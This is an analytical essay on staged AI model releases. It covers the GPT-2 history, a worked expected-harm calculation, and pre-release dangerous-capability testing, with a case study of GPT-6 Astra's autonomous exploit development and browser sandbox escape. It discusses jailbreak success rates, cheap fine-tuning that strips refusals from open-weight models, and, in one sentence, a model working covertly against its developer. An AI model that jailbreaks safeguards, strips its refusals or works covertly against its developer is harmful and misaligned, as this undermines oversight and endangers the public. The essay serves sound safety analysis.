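# When staged release of AI models adds safety value

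## What staged release is, and the argument that it can be superfluous

Staged release is the practice of limiting access to a new AI model at first and widening it later. In the narrow stage, the developer lets only some people use the model, leaves out some of its functions, or gives the public a weaker version. The developer looks for problems and fixes them before wide release, when the general public or any paying customer can use the full model. The term goes back to 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, an early text generator. A more recent example is from June 2026, when the US government asked OpenAI to open its GPT-5.6 model customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

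Staged release is meant to limit misuse, which means people deliberately using a model to do harm, such as running a fraud, breaking into computer systems or working towards a biological weapon. How much it helps is disputed. In *Staged release*, a short post about what AI companies should do, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that a developer that does four other things well hardly needs to stage its releases.

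### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model only to predict the next word, using the text of 8 million web pages, yet it could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, which was new. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version of the model.

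"Small" here refers to the number of parameters, or weights, which are the values that training adjusts and that, saved in a file, make up the model. The February version had 124 million, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI moved in May from withholding the full model to what it began calling a staged release.

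The plan relied on larger models writing coherent text more reliably, which made each version a milder preview of the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the company wanted time between releases to study risks and benefits, and to use what it learned from the smaller models in decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI also hoped that outside researchers would use the time to work on countermeasures, and that the public would learn to trust written text a little less. Meanwhile, it shared the unreleased versions with four research institutions, watched online forums for signs of abuse, and built software to detect machine-written text.

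Some results were reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose from 6.07 for the 355-million version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. Other results were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a small extra set of texts) on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it would then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. Those monitoring for actual misuse found little beyond discussion of it. Solaiman and colleagues found forum users discussing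 misuse after the February announcement, but most of them had a weak grasp of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

This is weaker evidence for staging than it may seem, because misuse would be absent whether staging had prevented harm or there had been little harm to prevent. Forum monitoring also could not detect the best-equipped actors, as the OpenAI report acknowledged, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Withholding the model gave less protection over time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger language models. OpenAI still finished its schedule, to give the field one complete test case. The most useful findings, such as the credibility scores, came largely from partners who already had access to the larger versions, and much less from watching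 the public use the smaller ones.

### From downloadable weights to an interface

Anyone could download all four versions of GPT-2. In 2020, OpenAI instead offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return its output, so the customer never holds the weights. The API opened with a free, two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI gave the need for revenue as its first reason in its announcement. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) also quoted its 2020 reasoning that an API was safer because nobody could predict how people would use the model, and access to an API can be adjusted after release.

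Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, worked out the theory of this change. A model's weights are information that people can copy and share, but people can also use the model as a tool without seeing the file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) compares an interface to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Through the interface, the developer can vet users, forbid some purposes, cap the number of queries, monitor use, and withdraw a function that turns out badly. Shevlane classed the GPT-2 release as "selective disclosure", not structured access. It was a crude form of selective disclosure, since the smaller models were worse at everything and not only at the risky things. *The artefacts of intelligence* (Shevlane 2023), a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, includes the GPT-2 release as a case study. The dissertation is the only earlier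 analysis of staged release that Stein-Perlman had come across.

The term "staged release" became less specific once people used models through an interface. Stein-Perlman observed that it no longer had a precise definition and gave three possible meanings.

A developer can release a weaker version of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The developer can then see how people use and misuse something similar to the full model, but has to extrapolate to the full model itself.

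A developer can admit only a few users at first, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's description of a longer sequence: internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small part of the user base, sometimes with countries and languages phased in as well. The early users have the real model, so any faults they find are in that model. But trusted testers are hardly representative of the people a developer is worried about.

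A developer can also release a model without some of its functions. Fine-tuning is the usual one to withhold, because a user who can retrain a model may be able to remove the safeguards it was trained with. Plugins, which connect a model to other services, can also be withheld. GPT-3's users could not fine-tune it at first, and OpenAI was still only planning to offer fine-tuning when Shevlane wrote.

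The forms are easy to combine, and developers seldom specify which one they mean. All of them give people outside the company access to the model. Stein-Perlman doesn't count internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model, as staged release.

### Four practices and a small step

The argument uses two terms from company policy. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published statement of which abilities in its most advanced models it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The danger threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or rules out release. One such policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As OpenAI described it in March 2024, the company graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and promised not to deploy a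 model at High or above unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

Stein-Perlman's claim, made a month later, is conditional. Staging "seems superfluous" if a developer already does all of the following well:

- It tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and the tests succeed in drawing out the most the model can do. The term for this is elicitation, and a test that elicits poorly will make a dangerous model look harmless.
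- It keeps a safety buffer, a margin between the capability it has measured and the danger threshold, in case the measurement came out too low.
- It makes the model hard to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal one works across many different requests.
- It monitors what users type and what data they submit for fine-tuning. Much of this work falls to classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and that can block a request or flag it for a person to look at.

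The post does not explain why these four should be enough, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A narrow stage can reveal two kinds of problem. The model may be more capable of harm than the tests indicated, or the use-time safeguards (the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account bans that operate while people are using the model) may let too much through. Good elicitation and a buffer deal with the first problem, and jailbreak resistance and monitoring deal with the second. If all of that holds, a developer has very little left to learn from a narrow stage.

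Stein-Perlman thought the condition did not hold in 2024, writing that "my impression is no lab is doing everything else very well yet". This is only an informed judgement, since the post gives no company-by-company evidence for it. Stein-Perlman also held that staged release becomes more important where testing is poor and safeguards are unreliable. Taken alone, the part of the argument about the four practices was therefore a reason to want staged release in 2024.

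The scepticism rested on a separate claim about the size of the steps. Few releases at the time advanced the frontier by much, and Stein-Perlman argued that small jumps hardly need smoothing. For example, if a developer keeps a new model from the public for two months, but last year's model is nearly as good and already on sale, the delay barely hinders a would-be attacker.

Stein-Perlman made an exception for what the post calls the danger zone, where "smallish advances in capabilities could enable catastrophic misuse" and staging would matter more. A ten-point gain on a general benchmark that is trivial for a model far below the danger threshold may be decisive for one just below it. A capability jump here therefore means a gain in dangerous capability that is large relative to the safety buffer. In April 2024 Stein-Perlman saw no warning signs that models had come that close to the threshold.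 Both this observation and the remark about small steps described the models of that time, and they could stop being true even if the argument's logic is sound.

Stein-Perlman then made a modest request of companies, ranking staging below most other things one might ask of them. Stein-Perlman said the proposal was improvised and invited better ones. It covered only closed models that were plausibly better than anything already released at some task relevant to misuse. Developers were asked to release such a model at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through long tasks, and to find and fix problems during this stage. Alternatively, they could give fuller access to trusted users, or to few enough untrusted users that they could monitor them closely, as long as they did so. Programmes that give vetted users functions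 blocked for everyone else are now called trusted access.

### The replies, and why nobody can recall weights

One reader doubted that the part about scaffolding was practical, since customers normally build their own. The reader thought that preventing this would be feasible but awkward, and that it is unclear how to define powerful scaffolding. A reply pointed out that a company may have private scaffolding that suits its model better than anything outsiders have, and could withhold it for a while. Another commenter thought that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service would rule out at least some forms of scaffolding, and that this was worth doing during a brief period of checking.

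The same commenter then named two points that the whole disagreement depends on. One was how much more capable the new model is than its predecessors. The commenter agreed that staging is unnecessary for a model that does little more than earlier ones, provided it also has no unpatched weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would reveal. This condition is a good one, because what attackers gain from a new model depends on the capability they can actually reach. A slightly more capable model can still be a large step for them if the old model's safeguards held and the new one's do not.

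The commenter's other crux was the release of weights. Staging implies not publishing them immediately, and the commenter wanted to demand at least this from companies such as X for any model said to match or exceed the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from closed-weight models, which people can use only through an interface. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even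 if OpenAI stopped distributing the file.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can also switch off the filters around it and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Developers have tried to train models that resist such tampering, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers can't monitor how a model is used on other people's machines either. OpenAI and Microsoft were able to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-4 because the hackers had to access it through OpenAI's servers.

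Half of Stein-Perlman's conditions cannot be met for open weights. Jailbreak resistance and monitoring both require users to reach the model through the developer. Only testing and the buffer remain, and a mistake in either is permanent. That makes a closed stage before the weights are released much more valuable than any stage before an ordinary wide release. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, sets out such a sequence: interface access for a limited group, then monitored access for everyone, and finally the weights, if the evidence from the earlier stages supports releasing them. This approach still depends on good security. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Irene Solaiman recounted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

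The argument for going slowly is weaker for closed models, because their developer can limit the harm from a mistake at wide release by patching a safeguard, banning an account or withdrawing the model. Some of the argument remains, because withdrawing a model does not undo a break-in that someone has already carried out with it. How much remains depends on whether a narrow stage is redundant when the testing, the buffer, the jailbreak resistance and the monitoring are all good, and whether a large capability jump changes the answer.

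## How a narrow stage reduces expected harm, with a worked calculation

A narrow stage can reduce misuse because fewer people have access, so fewer can exploit a flaw in the safeguards. The developer may also find the flaw and fix it before wide release, so that most attackers never can exploit it.

The second effect matters more. If nobody finds the flaw during the narrow stage, attackers can exploit it from the day of wide release, and the developer has only postponed the harm. The delay has some value if defenders use the time to repair their own systems, but the calculation below does not include that benefit.

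### The formula

The calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real model. It uses seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a harmful capability is open to attackers at release.
- *h* is the harm per day that they would do with it under wide release.
- *D* is the number of days the developer would need to find and fix the flaw after wide release.
- *d* is the chance that the narrow stage finds the flaw.
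- *s* is the narrow stage's share of normal exposure. At 0.02, attackers can do 2% as much harm per day as they could under wide release.
- *L* is the length of the narrow stage in days.
- *c* is the cost of each day of delay, including what the people who are still waiting lose.

Without a narrow stage, the expected harm is p·h·D. With one, attackers can do some harm during the stage itself, which comes to p·h·s·L. They can do the rest after wide release if the stage missed the flaw, which adds p·(1 − d)·h·D. Subtracting both amounts from p·h·D, and then subtracting the cost of the delay, gives the net value of the stage:

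V = p·h·(d·D − s·L) − c·L

The part in brackets is a number of days. On average, the narrow stage prevents d·D days of full-scale harm and adds harm equivalent to s·L such days. If it adds more than it prevents, it does not reduce expected harm, however dangerous the model is.

The quantity h includes only the harm that the new model adds to what attackers could already do, so Stein-Perlman's point about small steps amounts to saying that h is small.

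Suppose D = 20, d = 0.6, s = 0.02, L = 30 and c = 10. The stage then prevents 12 days of harm and adds 0.6 days, for a net reduction of 11.4 days, and the delay costs 300 units. The units are arbitrary. If one unit is a million dollars, each day of delay costs $10 million, and h = 1,000 means a billion dollars of harm a day.

### Where p comes from

If a developer's tests have found nothing alarming, attackers can do harm only if the model has a dangerous capability that the tests missed (probability m) and the use-time safeguards fail to block it (probability g). If the two failures are independent, the probability that attackers can do harm is p = m·g. A developer with weak testing and weak safeguards might have m = 0.5 and g = 0.3, which gives p = 0.15, while a careful developer might have m = 0.05 and g = 0.1, which gives p = 0.005.

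If the tests have already shown that the model is dangerous, m drops out and p = g. Better testing can't lower p any further, and the safety buffer is gone because the developer is knowingly releasing a model above the danger threshold.

| Situation | p | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak testing and safeguards, small capability jump | 0.15 | 100 | −129 |
| Weak testing and safeguards, larger jump | 0.15 | 1,000 | +1,410 |
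| Good testing and safeguards, larger jump | 0.005 | 1,000 | −243 |
| Good testing and safeguards, very large jump | 0.005 | 10,000 | +270 |
| Known danger, good safeguards | 0.1 | 1,000 | +840 |

The first three rows agree with what Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024. A small jump does not justify a narrow stage even for the weak developer, and a larger jump justifies one only if the developer's other practices are poor. The fourth row limits that argument, because good practices make p small but not zero, and a large enough h outweighs them.

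The last row is a more serious problem for the argument, because its developer has the same safeguards and the same h as the careful developer in the third row. The only difference is that the tests came back positive, which raises p from 0.005 to 0.1 and moves V from clearly negative to clearly positive.

Setting V to zero gives the break-even value of p, which is c·L / (h·(d·D − s·L)). This is about 0.26 at h = 100, 0.026 at h = 1,000 (300 / 11,400), and 0.0026 at h = 10,000. A developer probably can't estimate p well enough to distinguish a 2% chance from a 3% chance, so the formula can't settle cases near the break-even point. It is more useful for cases far from it.

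In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Because this danger was known, OpenAI had to justify the release by its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure looks like a measurement of g.

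The true value of g could be higher or lower than 8.5%. Attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded. But g could also be much lower, because the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that also protect it in normal use. In one of those tests, OpenAI allowed an attacker several attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all of them. That test comes closer to measuring g, although it still covers only one layer of protection.

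### Who the first users are

The chance of finding a flaw, d, depends heavily on who the first users are and what they do with the model. Suppose they are all trusted business customers who use it for their ordinary work. They will rarely type anything an attacker would, so d might be 0.05 instead of 0.6. At p = 0.15 and h = 1,000, V then falls from +1,410 to −240, because the stage prevents only one day of harm and adds 0.6 of a day, while its cost stays the same.

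Choosing even safer users would not help much. If they did no harm at all (s = 0), V would still be −150. The stage would need a d of about 0.13 to break even.

The first release of GPT-5.6 was somewhat like this. OpenAI described it as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the US government. Such partners can report bugs and unnecessary refusals, and skilled ones may show that the model is more capable than it appeared in tests. They are less likely to find a jailbreak unless asked to look for one. OpenAI also planned to continue its own testing during the preview, which could have raised d regardless of who the partners were.

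Friendly users can also be good at finding flaws. Red-teamers, whom a developer engages to attack its own model, look for the same things as real attackers, but a developer can employ them without releasing the model to anyone. The fair comparison is therefore between a 30-day narrow stage and 30 more days of internal testing, which would delay wide release by just as long. With the numbers used here, the stage must be at least three percentage points more likely than the extra testing to find the flaw, to make up for the exposure it adds. It might be if outside users bring tasks, tools and long conversations that no tester thought of. The stage also gives up a little less of the model's benefit during the delay, because some customers already have the model.

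Stein-Perlman also suggested admitting a small number of untrusted users and watching them closely. This could raise d but would also raise s, though only slightly if the group is small. At p = 0.15, h = 1,000 and d = 0.6, the stage could have a third of normal exposure before V fell to zero.

A developer also has to decide how long the stage should last. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described a first group of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model was reaching Business and Pro customers within a day. In this example, a one-day stage costs 10 instead of 300. With a known danger (p = 0.1 and h = 1,000), it is worthwhile if it has a 0.6% chance of finding the flaw. That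 is a low threshold, but one day is very little time to find anything.

If a narrow stage finds flaws at a steady rate, reaching 60% after 30 days, the best length for the known danger is about 53 days, and V rises to about 970. After that, each extra day loses more value than it is likely to save. For the weak developer with a small capability jump, this is true even of the first day.

### Three assumptions that can fail

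Multiplying m by g assumes that the tests and the safeguards fail independently, but they may well fail for the same reason. A developer that has not thought of some form of misuse will neither test for it nor build a classifier to catch it, and one that wrongly believes its model is harmless will probably protect it less. If the safeguards failed every time the tests missed a danger, the careful developer's p would be 0.05 instead of 0.005, and V at h = 1,000 would be +270 instead of −243. V would reach zero if the safeguards failed in slightly more than half of those cases.

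A similar problem affects measurements of g. If a developer trains a model to resist certain attacks and then tests it with the same attacks, the result will look better than it should. In its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI sensibly used a separate attacker model, which had played no part in producing the training data, to write half the prompts. The other half deserves less weight as evidence about new attacks.

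The formula also assumes that the developer fixes every flaw it finds before wide release. If it fixes only half of them, d is effectively 0.3, and V for the known danger drops from +840 to +240. If it fixes fewer than about 30%, V is negative. A developer may leave a flaw unfixed because it runs out of time or can't block a jailbreak without also blocking a lot of legitimate work. For Astra, OpenAI planned for a round-the-clock team to investigate and address new findings, and planned to retest the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Both measures make a fix more likely, but some flaws may not have a workable one.

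The last assumption is that harm accumulates steadily until the developer fixes the flaw. This is reasonable for fraud but much less so for a single disastrous attack, which may be over before anyone at the company knows about it. Being able to fix flaws quickly after wide release makes D small, which counts against staging. But that speed helps very little against such an attack, because the developer has to find the flaw before the attacker uses it.

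### Gradual rollouts in software engineering

Software companies have long released updates gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty update causes 20% of the requests it handles to fail. If the company sends only 5% of its traffic to the new version, 1% of all requests fail (5% × 20%), and engineers can withdraw the update before it does more damage.

Uber automated the process. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example in which a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and, on the fifth day, 100%. A statistical test continuously compares these users with a control group on measures such as app crashes and successful logins. If the new feature is doing worse, the system alerts the engineers, and they or the system can turn the feature off.

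Both companies insist that the first users should resemble the rest. Zhao and colleagues warned that a feature tested in a couple of cities may still fail when it launches in all of them. A representative early group is harder to achieve when testing for misuse, because the people who matter most are a small, hostile minority that the developer is trying to keep out.

Another difference is that software defects are usually easy to detect. A server returns an error code and a program counts it, so Google could assume that engineers need about as long to detect and reverse a fault at 5% of traffic as at 100%. That assumption is weaker for jailbreaks, because an attacker who has found one that works has good reason to hide it.

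In *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022) calculate the downtime from a failure as the share of users who have the update multiplied by the repair time. If a repair takes 10 units of time, a failure causes 1 unit of downtime when a tenth of users have the update and 10 units when everyone does. But a tenth of the users also find defects only a tenth as fast. The researchers conclude that no single schedule is likely to suit every organisation, because some care more about downtime and others about delay.

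Slower discovery is a serious objection to narrow stages when the harm comes from misuse. Thirty days at 2% exposure are equivalent to 0.6 days of wide release. If a flaw takes an average of 20 days to find under wide release, and discovery depends only on exposure, the narrow stage has about a 3% chance of finding it. On average, the stage would then prevent 0.6 days of wide-release harm but also add 0.6 days, leaving no net gain.

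To reach d = 0.6, the same amount of exposure has to be about 30 times as informative in the narrow stage as under wide release. This may be possible, because staff can read a large part of what a few hundred users do, which they can't do for millions, and red-teamers can concentrate on the most likely weaknesses. But this assumption is the most demanding one in the example, and a developer that just opens a model to a few customers and waits has no reason to expect it to hold.

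### The economics of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a larger version of this problem, in which a planner decides when each sector of an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In its numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Each sector that has adopted the technology by then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The planner becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster, and after 20 years without one, the estimated chance that the technology will lead to disaster has fallen to about 8%.

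The best course is to start slowly and accelerate later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as h does with a capability jump. This result holds when the possible damage is large, but when it is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

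Acemoglu and Lensman also found that private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. An AI company that calculated V from its own losses would have the same bias, because it would count all the revenue it lost during a delay but only some of the harm to other people. One remedy they considered is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. This resembles releasing a model without its riskiest functions.

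Two features of their analysis limit what it implies for closed AI models. First, the reason to delay disappears if every sector can switch back, and withdrawing a closed model at least partly achieves this. Second, they assumed that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. If that were true of AI models, a developer could learn as much by releasing nothing as by running a narrow stage.

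The economist Joshua Gans made the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), supposing that harms come to light only through real use, and in proportion to it. If adoption is reversible, this is generally a reason to adopt faster. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 40% chance of it also causing damage of 3 in each period, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting at once loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. Continuing only if it is safe then gains 0.54 on average, which outweighs the loss. With damage of 30 instead of 3, the average loss in the first period would be 11, far more than the same gain of 0.54.

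Gans found that partial adoption can be best when adoption is irreversible. Even a planner who expects more harm than good may accept a little adoption in order to learn, which is the closest his analysis comes to a narrow stage. His argument for speed assumes that learning is proportional to use. The 30-day stage at 2% exposure gained nothing under the same assumption. Someone who favours a narrow stage has to believe that a developer can learn far more per user from a small group than from the public.

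Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allowed for learning through both use and the passage of time. They asked what a regulator should do about a firm that knows more than the regulator and takes too little account of harm to others. They concluded that the regulator should limit how far the firm may expand in each period and revise the limit as information comes in. This gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns. The firm may expand more slowly than the limit allows, and society benefits if it does.

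The result depends on the assumption that expansion is irreversible, so it does not transfer directly to a closed model. It does suggest that a developer should not fix the length of a narrow stage in advance. If red-teamers are still finding new jailbreaks in the fourth week, the developer has a reason to extend the stage. A week without new jailbreaks is a reason to widen access only if people were looking for them.

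## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

In the formula, *m* is the chance that a model has a dangerous capability the developer's tests missed. Developers try to keep *m* small with dangerous-capability evaluations. They have to decide what to test, how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and which results would count as dangerous. A mistake in any of these can make a dangerous model look safe.

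### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what obstacles they face today. For known biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge of how to rescue a failing experiment. A model that could supply this knowledge would make the novice more dangerous.

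The developer then needs tasks that measure the skill without causing the harm. One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra has 322 questions written by specialists about troubleshooting in virology. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some test questions, and an ordinary score counts those refusals as wrong answers. The developer can instead test a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, or count every refusal as correct to get a deliberately high estimate. On a 60-question test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as correct. OpenAI compares the score with an expert baseline of 80%, so whether Astra beat the experts depended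 on how refusals were counted.

Next, the developer tries to elicit the model's full capabilities by testing different prompts, giving it tools, and allowing it several attempts and plenty of time. Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. After other researchers built better scaffolding around the same model, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

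The developer compares the results with scores it has chosen as warning signs. OpenAI's warning score for the virology test is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. Astra scored 56%, or 63% if refusals are counted as successes. It exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests of this kind and scored 45% on the fourth, below the warning score of 54%.

The last step is to judge whether the model has reached the danger threshold, which test scores alone can't settle. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and called this a precaution. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative, and studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory could still change the conclusion.

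### Why a failed task is weak evidence

A model that completes a task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but one that fails may still have the ability. It may have had the wrong tools, stopped too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have done enough to elicit a model's abilities.

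How much a negative result should reassure a developer depends on how often the test misses a capability the model has. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test misses a real capability 40% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 9%. If better elicitation cuts the miss rate to 5%, the same result lowers it to about 1%. This remaining chance is *m* in the formula, so the developer can't calculate *m* without knowing the test's miss rate.

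Adding tasks to a test for a dangerous capability helps only if they would miss the capability for different reasons. Three independent tests that each miss it 40% of the time will all miss it about 6% of the time, whereas three versions of one test may still all miss it nearly 40% of the time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found this problem in a set of eleven tasks meant to show that a model lacked the situational awareness needed to work covertly against its developer. Nine of the tasks depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file to finish. The reviewers treated the model's failures as weak confirmation that it lacked this awareness.

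Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can, in principle, rule out misuse without proving that a capability is absent, as long as they are better than attackers at finding it. Evaluators have some advantages because they can use versions of the model that do not refuse requests and can fine-tune it for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state with specialised staff, and that the evaluations of 2024 were not good enough to rule out misuse.

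A developer therefore rules a capability out by arguing that a serious attempt to find it failed, and rules it in by showing the model using it. Sometimes a developer can do neither. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted on this uncertainty by introducing isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and by pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It did not conclude that the model had met the threshold until 1 September, after more testing.

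A developer that acts as soon as it can't rule out a danger will sometimes take precautions it didn't need. If it waits until the danger is demonstrated, the model may be poorly protected for weeks. The first policy is safer, but under it tests can no longer justify a release on their own. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this problem in early 2025, when companies could still point to low scores as evidence of safety. In it, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. Once that argument fails, a developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold.

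### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in many strongly defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on strongly defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The disasters OpenAI had in mind included a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

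OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must write a working exploit. A task earns full marks if the model runs code of its own choosing in any of five attempts, and partial marks for partial progress. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

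The perfect score showed that Astra was very good at this kind of task, but not how good, because the benchmark had no harder tasks. OpenAI also thought the score might be inflated, because Astra may have seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one that was already public and succeeded with that. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, but recalling old flaws is of little use against software that has since been patched.

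The company therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra could not have memorised them. It still managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for Astra's skill. But 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample, and Astra started each task from a flaw that someone else had found. OpenAI also noted that the published results reflect Daybreak Blue, a form of access intended for defensive security work, so they do not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

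The expert-supervised runs came closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). They asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The specialists watched for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

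After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The specialists then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the official release's security measures, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

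The correction in the middle of the browser run kept OpenAI from reporting a success against a weaker target than the one people use. The corrected run is strong evidence that Astra can defeat a hardened target without expert guidance. It is weaker evidence about how often the model would succeed, because OpenAI described individual successes and did not give a success rate. Two targets may also not count as "many", and nobody was defending them during the runs.

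The security company Irregular provided a partial check in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, Astra took over part of a common browser, but only with the sandbox switched off. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

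Irregular's results seem to contradict OpenAI's own runs, but the two companies may have used different targets, defined "hardened" differently, or given the model different amounts of help, since Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures about whether Astra can ever defeat a hardened target, though Irregular's result is a good reason to doubt that it can do so across many systems. The Critical rating is therefore well supported as a precaution, but less so as a literal reading of the first definition.

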